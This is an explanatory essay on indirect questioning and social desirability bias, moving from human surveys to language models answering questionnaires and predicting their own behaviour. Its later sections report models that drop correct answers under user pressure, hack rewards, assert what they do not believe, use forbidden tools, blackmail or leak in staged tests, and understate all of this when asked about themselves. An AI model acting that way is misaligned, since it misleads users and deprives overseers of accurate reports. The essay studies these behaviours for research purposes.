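This account requires complete projection. In the formula for a mixed answer, either the weight *w* on the respondent's own position is 1, or respondents' picture of the group, *G*, happens to match their own value. If neither holds, the gap between the direct answer and the inferred one is, ignoring noise,

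*D − I = u + (1 − w)(S − G)*

The first term is the flattery that economists want to remove. The second depends on whether respondents think other people care less or more than they do. Suppose *w* is 0.3 and the woman believes others value the wetland at €6. Her prediction is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = €7.20, and the gap is €7.80, although only €5 of it is flattery. If she believes others value it at €14, her prediction is €12.80 and the gap is €2.20.

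Economists who use the method disagree about whether it needs projection. Grilli, Notaro and Raffaelli (2025), in *Around and beyond the cheap talk script in Choice Experiments*, list projection among its limitations because they treat the answers as forecasts of what others would do. Accurate forecasts would also be enough for a cost-benefit analysis, which needs only the average value. But the method would then depend mainly on respondents' knowledge of other people, and little on their candour about themselves.

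### Tests with and without real sales

The best evidence for inferred valuation comes from comparisons with real payments. Stachtiaris, Drichoutis and Klonaris (2011), in *Preference reversals in contingent and inferred valuation methods*, report that the inferred values in Lusk and Norwood's first experiment were close to what people actually paid and lower than what people said they would pay.

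In *Bridging the gap between laboratory experiments and naturally occurring markets* (2009), Lusk and Norwood compared laboratory valuations with behaviour in the field. The goods included organic beef and an environmentally friendly dishwashing liquid, according to the review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021). In the laboratory, people overstated their preferences for fairly familiar goods with a moral side and understated their preferences for an unfamiliar good with little moral appeal. A wish to look good cannot explain the understatement, which Lusk and Norwood attributed to unfamiliarity. In some cases the conventional value was more than twice the inferred one. They concluded that inferred valuation could narrow the difference between laboratory and field for goods with a moral side.

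The field data matter more than the ratio, since an error in either value can make the conventional value twice the inferred one. Even if inferred values matched purchases on average, as Epley and Dunning found for students' estimates of their peers, they would not show which shoppers will buy organic beef.

Most later studies have had no sales to compare the answers with. Lopez-Becerra and Alcon asked people what they and others would pay to protect a stretch of the coast of Murcia in Spain, and people's own values were 2.8 times as high as those they predicted for others. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* also covers an experiment on environmental donations in which people predicted lower values for others than they gave for themselves, and a 2016 study in which the predicted values were as low as 60% of their own. Researchers usually take gaps like these as a measure of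 social desirability bias. They therefore assume that the lower figure is more accurate, which reverses the more-is-better rule.

Grilli and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on this assumption. They analyzed 370 interviews with visitors to a natural park in Sardinia about schemes that would use sheep grazing to look after the land. Each scheme came with a price for an annual entry card. In six questions, visitors chose between schemes, and in six others they predicted what percentage of other visitors would choose each one. The researchers also tried three ways of encouraging honesty in the direct questions: thanking people in advance for being honest, telling them that policymakers would use the results, and inviting them to sign an oath. None of these lowered the values compared with a standard request to treat the cost as real.

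The predictions for other visitors were much lower, which the researchers consider a strong sign of social desirability in the direct answers. They also argue that the method works best for public benefits, because the one private benefit in the survey, a chance to join the shepherds at dawn, showed no significant difference. A simpler explanation is that visitors valued the dawn visit at only about €3 even when asked directly, so a drop was harder to detect. Dividing the coefficient for each benefit by the one for cost gives the implied payment, and the payment for the dawn visit falls to about 30% of its direct value, as do the payments for the other benefits.

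As at Chicago, the respondents and the people they were asked about came from the same population, so the two averages should have matched if everybody had been candid and well informed. Instead, they differed by a factor of three. The oath and the other appeals to honesty changed nothing, so many visitors may have sincerely believed they cared more about the park than other people did.

### Cheap meat and the average American

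The same ambiguity affects the best-known figures from this research. *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning* (Lusk and Norwood, 2009) reports a survey of US households in which 15.6% of respondents thought low meat prices were more important than the well-being of farm animals, but 67.5% said the average American thought so. Lusk and Norwood concluded that people care much less about farm animals than they say. Norwood told AgWired, an agricultural news site, that people tend to give answers that make them look good, and that he believed the indirect questions had better captured their true feelings.

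As with the Chicago question about the average student, the 67.5% is the share of respondents who hold a belief about the majority, so it does not estimate how many people put prices first. Still, the two answers are hard to reconcile. Either most Americans put prices first and at least 34 of every 50 who do so denied it, or most do not and two thirds of respondents misjudged their compatriots. The Ugandan tax study showed that denial on that scale is possible. Misjudgement is also possible, since Perkins and Berkowitz found almost the same pattern in students' answers about drinking, and researchers on that subject concluded that the students were wrong about one another. Lusk and Norwood instead concluded that their respondents were misreporting their own views.

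They based this partly on earlier research on indirect questioning. But Fisher's results, the foundation of that research, could also have come from respondents' low opinion of others. Shoppers' purchases of meat from better-treated animals at a known extra cost would be much stronger evidence.

### The X effect

When the good is a vacuum cleaner, people say that others would pay more than they would themselves. If people flattered themselves only about worthy goods, the two figures should be about the same. Frederick (2012), in *Overestimating Others' Willingness to Pay*, showed that people generally overestimate what others will pay.

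*Why do we overestimate others' willingness to pay?* (Matthews, Gheorghiu and Callan, 2016) describes his first demonstration. Marketing students entered private bids for ten products in an auction, then estimated the median bid for each. Their estimates averaged 40% too high. The error persisted when they were paid for accuracy, and when they were asked about a named acquaintance or the next person to take part. A 2011 press summary, *From teddy bears to iPhones, we overestimate what others will pay for*, reports the same bias among MBA students, a broad online sample of Americans and picnickers in Boston.

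The error is specific to spending money. People did not overestimate the prices at which others would sell, or the number of pencils others would sharpen to earn a product. They also did not think others liked the products more. Frederick tested several explanations, rejected them all, and named the result "the X effect".

Matthews and colleagues suspected that people imagine others to be richer than they are. In their first study, 190 people estimated on average that 61% of the other participants had more money than they did. For each of ten products, a majority said the typical participant would pay more than they would, from 67% for a pineapple to 90% for a digital watch. People who thought others were richer also tended to think others would pay more, and a later study indicated that the first belief contributes to the second. But in the first study, beliefs about money accounted for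 only about 4% of the variation, so most of the X effect remains unexplained.

The table compares the Sardinian park study with another of their studies, in which 408 people stated the most they would pay for a product, and then the most they thought the next person to take the survey would pay. The park figures are payments calculated from the coefficients.

| Good | Respondent would pay | Others would pay, according to respondents |
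|---|---|---|
| Landscape shaped by sheep grazing | €12.40 | €4.00 |
| Biodiversity on firebreaks | €10.60 | €3.10 |
| Dawn visit with shepherds | €3.00 | €0.90 |
| 40 Belgian chocolates | $15.87 | $22.07 |
| Vacuum cleaner | $83.78 | $114.20 |
| Smartwatch | $77.42 | $126.85 |

This pattern gives some support to inferred valuation, because the respondents claimed to be more generous than others only about the park. But if people overestimate what others would spend on chocolates, they may do the same for wetlands, which would make the inferred value too high even if it is lower than the direct one. An inferred value that matches real payments could result from two errors cancelling out.

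The study by Stachtiaris and colleagues shows both tendencies within one set of goods. They showed shoppers outside supermarkets, 588 in a first experiment and 192 in a second, pictures of olive oil, apples or eggs. The products were organic or, in the first experiment, carried a label certifying their origin. Half the shoppers chose a price range for themselves and half chose one for the average consumer. For olive oil, shoppers who seldom bought the labelled product usually gave higher values for the average consumer than similar shoppers gave for themselves. Someone who never buys organic oil may well assume that other people buy more of it.

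The inferred values were lower, as the theory predicts, mainly among regular buyers who felt they ought to buy such products. Only about 6% of the shoppers in the second experiment often bought organic olive oil, so the result for them depends on about 11 people. For eggs, the inferred values were never significantly lower.

The researchers also tested whether the valuations were consistent. A bottle of organic olive oil plus a small bottle of ordinary oil should be worth at least as much as the organic bottle alone. Shoppers who saw both offers generally valued the larger one more. When each shopper saw only one offer, the value of the larger one was not significantly higher in five of eight comparisons using inferred values and two of eight using direct values. The evidence is thin because the second experiment had only about 32 shoppers in each group and could easily have missed a real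 difference.

The X effect is also another possible interpretation of the experiments in *The Phantom of the ‘Responsible Consumer’*, which had 306 and 334 participants. Respondents thought a typical German would feel less responsible for a product's carbon footprint than they did (4.09 against 5.51 on the seven-point scale) and would be much more likely to buy the product. Kilian and Mann claim that respondents answer indirect questions by projecting, and that these results show how far consumers overstate their sense of responsibility.

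Their neutral items were about how well the product works, so they do not rule out the X effect. People in the auction studies expected others to pay more than they would themselves, even though they thought others liked the products no more than they did. A better control would be a question about buying something uncontroversial.

If randomised response removes embarrassment but the question is still about the respondent, any further shift under indirect questioning may come from beliefs about other people. The second experiment gives weak evidence of such a shift. On the item about a guilty conscience, the two methods gave nearly the same average, 4.75 and 4.64. On the item about buying the shoe, randomised response raised the average from 2.50 to 3.33 and the indirect question raised it to 3.88, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

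### Which other people?

Canadian researchers have tried to separate the two terms in the gap by changing the group that the question asks about. Zambrano Orellana (2019), in *Inferred Valuation as a Tool to Alleviate Social Desirability Bias*, first compared people's own votes with the votes they predicted for others in four surveys about wetlands, species at risk, rockfish and lake sturgeon, each with between 262 and 1,811 respondents. Own and predicted votes differed significantly in all four, which she interprets as evidence of social desirability bias. Older respondents appeared more prone to the bias in every survey, and women in two. But the gap could be larger among older people because they flatter themselves more, or because they expect less of their fellow citizens.

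Entem, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Using inferred valuation to quantify survey and social desirability bias*, asked respondents to predict the votes of two groups instead of one. Respondents to a survey on species at risk said how they would vote on a proposal, how they thought other participants would vote, and how they thought people in their region would vote in an actual referendum. The three answers implied different values.

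Other participants answer the same hypothetical survey as the respondent, so a difference between the respondent's own vote and their prediction for other participants points to social desirability. The region's voters would face a real referendum with a real cost, so a further difference between the predictions for participants and for voters points to other problems with surveys. Suppose 60% of respondents say they would vote yes, and respondents predict 50% support among participants and 40% in the referendum. On this reasoning, 10 percentage points come from social desirability and 10 from the survey being hypothetical.

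The separation is not perfect. Respondents may expect other participants to give flattering answers about themselves too, and so raise their prediction for that group, which would make social desirability look smaller than it is. They may also think that people who fill in surveys about endangered species are more public-spirited than their neighbours, whatever the form of the vote.

In *What would others do?*, a 2023 paper on cleaning up contaminated water from the oil sands of northern Alberta, the economist Jerico Fiestas Flores examined how much the group matters. Respondents predicted the preferences of their neighbours and of the average citizen, and reported how similar their own income was to each group's. The paper covers both what people would pay for the clean-up and what compensation they would accept. Fiestas Flores found signs of social desirability bias. Perceived similarity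 also influenced the predictions, but not always in the direction his model implied. He concludes that this calls the validity of inferred valuation into question.

He recommends giving respondents detailed information about the group, which should improve their forecasts. But a rational respondent who learns more about others relies less on her own case, and Krueger and Clement's students moved in that direction, though too little. The better informed respondents are, the less their answers will reflect their own valuations, which are what Lusk and Norwood set out to recover.

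## 2024 to 2026: language models answer the questionnaires

Language models learn from far more writing about other people than any survey respondent will read. Human respondents who learn more about a group rely less on themselves as a guide to it, so a model's answer about other people could reveal a lot about those people and almost nothing about the model. Whether this matters depends on why the researcher gave the model the questionnaire.

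### Two uses, two kinds of correct answer

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people, a method called silicon sampling. They give the model a demographic profile, such as a 43-year-old independent who does not attend church, and ask it to answer a survey question as that person would. Repeating this for thousands of profiles produces an artificial sample, which is scored against real people's answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) distinguishes studies that compare each simulated answer with the matching real person's from studies that compare only the overall distributions. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a policy and the model answers "yes" for 60 profiles picked at random. The distributions match exactly, but on average only 52 of the 100 answers match the right person's.

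Other researchers ask a model about itself, for example whether it tends to refuse harmless requests, so the correct answer depends on what the model does. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about typical chatbot habits and put each one to 25 models 30 times. The models also replied to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies. Each model described itself consistently, but the correlation between the self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged only 0.09. The people agreed fairly well (0.51) with a panel of models that rated the same habits, so poor rating does not explain the low correlation. Only wordiness had a sizeable correlation (0.40), and with only 25 models even that could be chance.

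Narrower questions predict behaviour better in favourable conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions in four specific tasks, then set them the tasks. Within one conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at about 0.40 on three of the tasks, which is similar to the figure for people. Scores on a general personality questionnaire did not predict behaviour. When the task came in a new conversation, the correlation collapsed for most models. Much of it had therefore depended on the earlier answers being in the text the model was continuing.

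Developers train chatbots to be considerate, so a model that gives itself top marks for consideration may be describing its behaviour accurately, even though the same marks would be a poor estimate of how Americans answer. Researchers who report social desirability bias in a model therefore need to specify what they are comparing its answers with, such as its actual behaviour or people's answers.

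### A personality test in batches

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, compared models with themselves. They used a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, with answers from 1 to 5, and varied how many questions they put in each prompt. Every batch began a new conversation. These are GPT-4's average scores:

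| Trait | One question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

People generally prefer to score low on neuroticism and high on the other four traits, and GPT-4's scores moved in the preferred direction on all five. The average shift was very large, at 1.2 times the standard deviation among people. Every other model tested shifted the same way. When the number of questions per prompt rose from one to ten, the shift ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4, and newer and larger models tended to shift more.

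Salecha and colleagues think the models' answers change when the prompt is recognizable as a personality test. Given five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. The better evidence is an experiment in which the prompt told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test. Even with a single question, its answers became more socially desirable by about as much as they did when it saw five questions without being told.

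A habit of agreeing with whatever the question says could produce some of the same shifts. To test this, the researchers negated every item, so that agreeing would lower the score on a desirable trait. GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54. A habit of agreeing can therefore explain at most part of the effect.

These results don't show which set of answers was accurate, because there was no record of GPT-4's behaviour to compare them with. The single-question scores all lie close to 3, the middle of the scale, so they could be noncommittal rather than candid. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers more direct evidence of flattering self-description. It found that models' direct reports understated their harmful behaviour, and that asking about AI in general removed most of the understatement.

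### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Psychologists have long used forced-choice questionnaires to make faking harder. Respondents who rate statements one at a time can agree with every flattering one, but in a forced-choice questionnaire they must choose between statements such as "I finish what I start" and "I make friends easily." This works only if the two statements sound about equally good.

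In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), Okada, Furukawa and Bunji built a test for models that pairs statements of similar desirability. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 personality statements on a nine-point scale, checked the ratings against human norms, and selected 30 pairs. The statements in each pair described different traits, and their ratings differed by at most 0.18 points. Respondents said on a seven-point scale which statement was more accurate and by how much.

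Okada and colleagues scored the answers with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the trait levels most likely to have produced a set of answers. Counting the choices would give everyone the same total, so a respondent high on all five traits would look like one low on all five.

They invented 50 personas with known levels of each trait and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play them. Each persona took the test once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to make a really good impression. For each trait, the measure of desirable responding is

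*d = average shift between the two conditions / standard deviation of the shifts*

with the sign set so that a positive number always means a more flattering answer. If the 50 personas moved by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, *d* would be 2.

Okada and colleagues tested nine models on five traits, giving 45 comparisons. When the models rated the same 60 statements separately, all 45 showed a significant shift towards the flattering answer. With matched pairs, only four did. A test that measured nothing would also show no shift, so the researchers checked how well the honest scores recovered the traits they had assigned. The pairs did somewhat worse than separate ratings, though for most models the correlation with the assigned traits stayed above 0.5.

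The two formats were not tested quite equally, because the models gave 60 ratings in one and 30 comparisons in the other. Fewer answers produce noisier scores, which would tend to reduce both *d* and the recovery of the assigned traits. The shorter test may therefore explain some of the apparent resistance to faking and some of the poorer trait recovery.

The measure is narrower than its name suggests. A model that gives flattering answers after being told to make a good impression is following the instruction. Okada and colleagues call this setup a stress test, and it shows how much distortion a format permits. The models in Salecha's study had no such instruction, so the shifts there are closer to the bias that would affect an ordinary survey. The correct answers in Okada's study were the traits of invented people, so the results provide little evidence about the models' own tendencies.

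### Simulated voters and third-person wording

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried third-person wording on simulated voters, citing Fisher's 1993 experiments as a precedent. Their benchmark was the 2020 American National Election Studies, with 5,441 respondents. They created 5,441 profiles from eight characteristics: race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance, interest in politics and how often the person discussed politics. They drew each characteristic separately, so the sample has realistic totals for each one but includes some people with unlikely combinations.

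Three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, answered ten questions for every profile. The questions covered racial diversity, gender roles, the economy, drug addiction, climate change, gay marriage, refugees, health insurance, guns and income inequality.

The researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the simulated answers were from the real ones. If *P* is the distribution of human answers, *Q* the model's and *M* the average of the two, then

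*JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)*

where *KL(P‖M)* multiplies the share of *P* on each answer by the base-2 logarithm of that share divided by *M*'s, and adds up the results. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If people split 50–50 between two options and the model splits 90–10, it is about 0.15.

A model that split 10–90 would have the same divergence, with the error in the opposite direction. Chapala and colleagues therefore added a signed desirability gap. They labelled the answer that sounds most acceptable, such as more government help with health insurance, and subtracted the share of people who chose it from the model's share. For questions with an ordered scale, they compared average positions, divided by the length of the scale. In the example, the gap is +0.4 for one model and −0.4 for the other. They calculated the gap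 for nine questions, leaving out the one about the economy because it had no desirable answer.

With the original wording, all three models leaned towards the desirable answers, by an average of 0.22 for the smaller Llama, 0.12 for the larger one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. The larger Llama's average understates its bias, because it leaned too far in opposite directions on different questions.

The researchers then reworded the questions. Instead of asking for an opinion directly, the prompt asked how "this respondent" would assess the matter. For four of the ten questions they made further changes, such as removing words like "good" and "bad", or asking about refugee policy instead of refugees. They also tested the third-person wording without those changes. The table shows the average results over nine questions, with the gap measured by its size, whichever direction it ran in:

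| Model and measure | Original wording | Change with full rewording | Change with third person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, divergence | 0.172 | −0.026 | −0.039* |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gap | 0.314 | −0.065* | −0.064* |
| Llama-3.1-70B, divergence | 0.141 | +0.005 | +0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, gap | 0.178 | +0.043 | +0.029 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, divergence | 0.078 | −0.019 | −0.017 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, gap | 0.198 | −0.050 | −0.043* |

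Full rewording brought two of the three models closer to the human answers but did not help the larger Llama. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval across questions excludes zero. An average gain without one could easily disappear on another set of questions. With full rewording, only the change in the smaller Llama's gap has an asterisk. With third-person wording alone, the changes in both of the smaller Llama's measures and in GPT-4.1-mini's gap have one. Even these gains were modest and left about four fifths of each gap.

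Rewording a question can make a model's answers less like those of human respondents, as it did for the larger Llama on gay marriage. With the original wording, the model already chose "favor" less often than the human respondents did, so there was no desirability bias to remove, and the new wording pushed it further towards "oppose".

The other remedies did worse. Reverse-coding, which had roughly halved the shift in GPT-4's personality scores, increased the average divergence for all three models. Reversing one question probably changed its meaning, from whether a man should work while a woman keeps house to whether they should share both jobs. For GPT-4.1-mini, a preamble promising not to judge the answers worsened both the divergence and the gap, as did an instruction to value logic over emotion.

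GPT-4.1-mini also answered eight of the questions for comparison with the 2024 survey. Third-person rewording helped on climate change, racial diversity, drug addiction and gay marriage, as it had with the 2020 data. The rewording was also tested on ten questions from another survey in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. It reduced both the divergence and a positive gap in all three countries on only two of those questions.

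On every question labelled as having a desirable answer, that answer was also more popular on the left. A left-leaning model and a model that favours respectable answers would therefore produce the same gap, and any rewording that narrows the gap also moves the simulated public to the right. Drug addiction is a cleaner test because left and right hardly disagree about it. GPT-4.1-mini's gap on that topic narrowed from 0.30 to 0.24.

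### What a closer match to voters can show

One could read these results as Fisher read his. On this view, a model learns human prejudices from human writing, further training covers them with polite answers, and asking about somebody else avoids the effect of that further training. The answers to the reworded questions would then be closer to the model's real leanings.

Fisher asked about a typical buyer to learn about the person answering, whereas Chapala and colleagues asked about a voter to learn about voters, and compared the model's answers with what voters said. A model can come closer to what voters said when its own leaning affects its answers less.

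In the formula for a mixed answer, *I = wS + (1 − w)G*, suppose a model's own default (*S*) is to choose more health spending 90% of the time, while its training data imply, correctly, that 60% of voters would (*G*). If the original wording puts a weight (*w*) of 0.8 on the default, the model will choose more spending for 84% of profiles. If third-person wording lowers the weight to 0.5, the figure falls to 75%. The answers then match voters more closely but contain less information about the model.

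Chapala and colleagues offer three explanations. Third-person wording may make the prompt look less like an evaluation. It may reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, because the model no longer has to state an opinion to someone. Or it may change the task from playing a person to predicting that person's answers. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. Only the last clearly involves knowledge of other people, but even if one of the others were correct, the study would still need independent evidence of the model's leanings, such as how it handles topics like refugees or health insurance in its ordinary work.

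They also warn that a closer match does not make the sample representative. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested this with the European Social Survey, using 685 people in each of 30 countries and 42 questions. Two small models answered as each person in the first-person condition and predicted the person's answer in the third-person condition. For the Qwen model, the correlation between simulated and real answers within a country averaged 0.027 in the first person and 0.029 in the third. A simple statistical calculation from five demographic facts reached 0.21. The Llama model's third-person results were unusable because almost a quarter of its replies contained no readable answer.

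The same Qwen model did much better at ranking countries once the prompt named them. When the prompt gave only a person's gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and further personal details did not consistently improve it. Wang concludes that the name triggers an assumption about the country that the rest of the profile does not revise. In the terms used for human respondents, this is a stereotype of the referent. It was partly accurate, but the average of a country's neighbours came closer to the real figures.

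Wang also found that Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 10 of the 13 questions whose numbers ran against the direction of the wording. Most of these errors disappeared when the prompt named the two ends of the scale in words. A model's answers to a reversed question may therefore change because it misreads the scale, rather than because of how respectable the answer sounds.

### Inkblots, lists and vignettes

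Other indirect techniques have had mixed results on models. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the projective clinical tests that inspired Haire. Models played characters with known personality traits or levels of depression and suicide risk, and responded to newly generated inkblots, pictures and unfinished sentences. Other models then interpreted the replies. When the prompt encouraged respectable answers, ordinary questionnaire scores shifted that way, most strongly on suicidal thoughts, while projective test scores barely changed. Under neutral conditions, the questionnaires were slightly more accurate for personality traits.

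Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, gave list experiments to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The basic list had two true statements, such as that dolphins are mammals, and two false ones. Each model reported agreeing with more statements when the list also included "Mass surveillance can sometimes be justified." Claude Sonnet 4.5's count also rose with added statements about torture, discrimination and a first nuclear strike, although it had never said "yes" to any of them when asked directly. Adding a plainly false statement about the sun left the counts unchanged, so the models were not just giving higher numbers for longer lists.

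Chupilkin reads this as approval that direct questions fail to bring out. But these lists don't hide the models' answers, because anyone who knows that dolphins are mammals and that the Earth is not flat can see that a count of three means agreement with the sensitive statement. Something other than secrecy must have changed the answers. Perhaps the models are less used to refusing when asked for a number than when asked for a yes or no. The control statement about the sun is also easy to judge because it is plainly false. A harmless but debatable control, such as "Zoos can sometimes be justified", would show whether the models count differently when a statement has no clear answer.

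In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four vignette surveys to human samples and 11 models. Vignettes work much like Haire's shopping lists, except that respondents read a description of the person and the researcher varies several details at once. Respondents don't have to say what they think of a group, so the method reduces social desirability bias in people. Some of the models were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had further training to follow instructions.

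In one survey, respondents acted as landlords and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. German respondents rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans, while four of the six instruction-trained models rated trans women 0.05 to 0.15 points higher than those men. Weeber and colleagues think that words such as "trans" trigger the respectable answers that models learned in their further training. Because a vignette has to use such words, they think it provokes the bias it was meant to avoid.

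Their evidence for the role of training is uneven. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B marked trans women down by 0.18, much as people did, but the base version of Mistral marked them up by 0.17. To show that the favourable ratings were a surface effect, the researchers also gave the models ambiguous questions where one possible answer fits a stereotype. The models often chose that answer, and the six instruction-trained ones had bias scores of 17 to 38 on questions about age. On questions about gender identity, however, four of those six scored below 2, which gives little sign that the vignettes had hidden a prejudice in those four models.

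## September 2026: asking models about AI systems in general

Fisher showed in 1993 that indirect questions changed people's answers, but he had no purchase records to check whether the new answers were truer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar could check language models' answers against their behavior. They asked models how often they would do something and how often AI agents in general would do it, then compared both answers with how often each model had done it. Researchers can measure a model's behavior by putting it in the same situation 50 times and counting, whereas they can rarely find out how often a manager has paid bribes.

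### From an exam question to a percentage

The experiment used nine tests built on public benchmarks. Each test has several conditions, or versions of the situation, in which the model may behave differently.

| Test | What the researchers measured | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Dropping a correct answer when the user insists on another | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points | 23 |
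| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 23 |
| DiscrimEval | Changing a decision, such as a loan approval, with the applicant's age, sex or race | 33 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | 10 |
| MASK | Asserting something the model does not believe, under pressure to do so | 9 |
| Airline policy | Making a change to a booking that the airline forbids | 7 |
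| Airline hand-offs | Passing the customer to a human | 7 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die in a staged scenario | 24 |

In the sycophancy test, each condition is an exam subject, such as law. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on the subject, and after each answer the user objects and says that a different option is right. If the model gets 15 law questions right at first and then abandons six of those answers, its measured sycophancy rate for law is 6 out of 15, or 40%.

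The researchers then asked the model to predict that rate. They described the situation and asked in how many of "100 situations like this" it would change its answer. For the generic-subject question, they asked how many of "100 capable AI agents that each faced exactly this situation" would do so. They also asked both questions with the test items in view. In that version, the model read an actual law question and the user's objection, then gave the probability of giving in on that item. Its prediction for law was the average over 20 items.

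Doing this for 23 subjects gives 23 predictions and 23 measured rates. The correlation between them measures ordering accuracy, which is whether the model predicts higher rates for subjects where it gives in more readily, such as law, than for subjects where it gives in less readily, such as chemistry. The average difference between them is the level error. When a model gave the same prediction for every subject, Blandfort and Pawar scored the correlation as zero.

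The researchers tested nine models from Meta, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Anthropic. Six were small or medium-sized. They tested the other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both without step-by-step reasoning and with a little of it, which makes 12 entries. They developed their questions on a separate set of conditions, wrote down 13 predictions, and then scored the conditions in the table once. Nine predictions held as stated and one held in part.

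### Whose behaviour the answers fit

These are the average correlations between predicted and measured rates:

| Who answered, and about whom | From a description | With the test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself (averaged) | +0.10 | +0.35 |

A model's description of itself barely predicted where it would misbehave. Seeing the items helped a good deal, but it helped just as much when the question was about AI agents in general. With items, the 95% interval for the difference between the two questions runs from 0.10 in favour of asking about AI agents in general to 0.03 in favour of asking about the model itself.

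In the last row, the average could do better even if each model knew a little about itself, because averaging several models' answers removes noise that remains in a single model's answer. A fairer comparison checks one model's answers against every model's behaviour in turn. With the items in view, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. If the models had been describing themselves in particular, the first correlation should have been clearly higher.

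There were earlier signs of self-knowledge. On the development conditions, answers fitted the model's own behaviour better by 0.21 on PropensityBench and by 0.17 on the exam questions. Blandfort and Pawar predicted that both advantages would recur, but in the final scoring they were −0.11 and +0.03.

A side experiment suggests that the apparent advantage on exam questions may have come from projection. Six models read the questions and predicted how well another model, which was named, would do. Their predictions fitted their own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Models seem to predict that others will do badly on the questions they do badly on themselves.

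The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated with it at 0.53 and required no questions. Much of what one model does is therefore what AI models do generally. This explains how an answer about AI agents can predict a particular model's behaviour without containing any information about that model. Once the researchers had allowed for the other models' behaviour, a model's description of itself added nothing measurable. Its answers when it could see the items added a little (0.12), mostly on discrimination and sycophancy. That remainder could come from self-knowledge or from reading the items well.

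### How much harm the models reported

Models predicted more favourable rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, a pattern that resembles social desirability bias in people. Across the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, their predictions for themselves were 15 points lower when working from a description and 9 points lower with the items in view. On the exam questions, where a high rate reflects well on the model, their predictions for themselves were 7 points higher from a description and 2 points higher with the items. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it was not among their 13 predictions.

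The table gives the level errors from a description alone, in percentage points. A negative number means the prediction was too low.

| Test | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Airline policy | −12 | −5 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 |
| Capability | −8 | −15 |

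The generic question came closer to the truth on five of the six harmful behaviours. The exception was reward hacking, where models' estimates of how often they would choose the wrong answer for points were nearly right, but their estimates for other AI agents were far too high. Reward hacking also contributes more than any other test to the 15-point average shift, which falls to about 11 points without it.

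The generic question looks more accurate than it was when errors are averaged, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Over all usable combinations of model and test, the average error was −19 points for the direct question and −7 for the generic one. The average absolute error was 25 points for the direct question and 27 for the generic one, or 23 and 24 with the items in view. Asking about AI agents in general therefore reduces the tendency to answer too low, but it does not bring the typical prediction closer to the measured rate. It may help a researcher estimate an overall rate across many situations, but not the rate in a particular one.

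PropensityBench shows the clearest difference between asking models about themselves and asking them about AI agents in general. In it, an agent can do its job with a safe tool or a forbidden one that works equally well, and the pressure to use the forbidden tool increases during the job. All the models flatly denied that they would use the forbidden tool in every condition, so their answers did not distinguish between conditions. They gave graded answers when asked about capable AI agents, and these correlated at 0.26 with their own behaviour.

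The answers about AI systems in general were graded, but that doesn't make them candid. The models put their own rate at about zero, which was 42 points too low, so the real rate must have averaged roughly 42% among the entries that used the tool at all. The generic answers were 35 points too low, so they must have averaged only about 7%.

When Blandfort and Pawar asked about a rival system by name, the six smaller models also denied that it showed the behaviour. A wish to protect their own reputation would not explain this. Perhaps the models have learned that no named AI assistant does such things. The older Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers used as an outside analyst, gave graded answers about each named model, but those answers fitted that model no better than the others.

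### What changes when the wording changes

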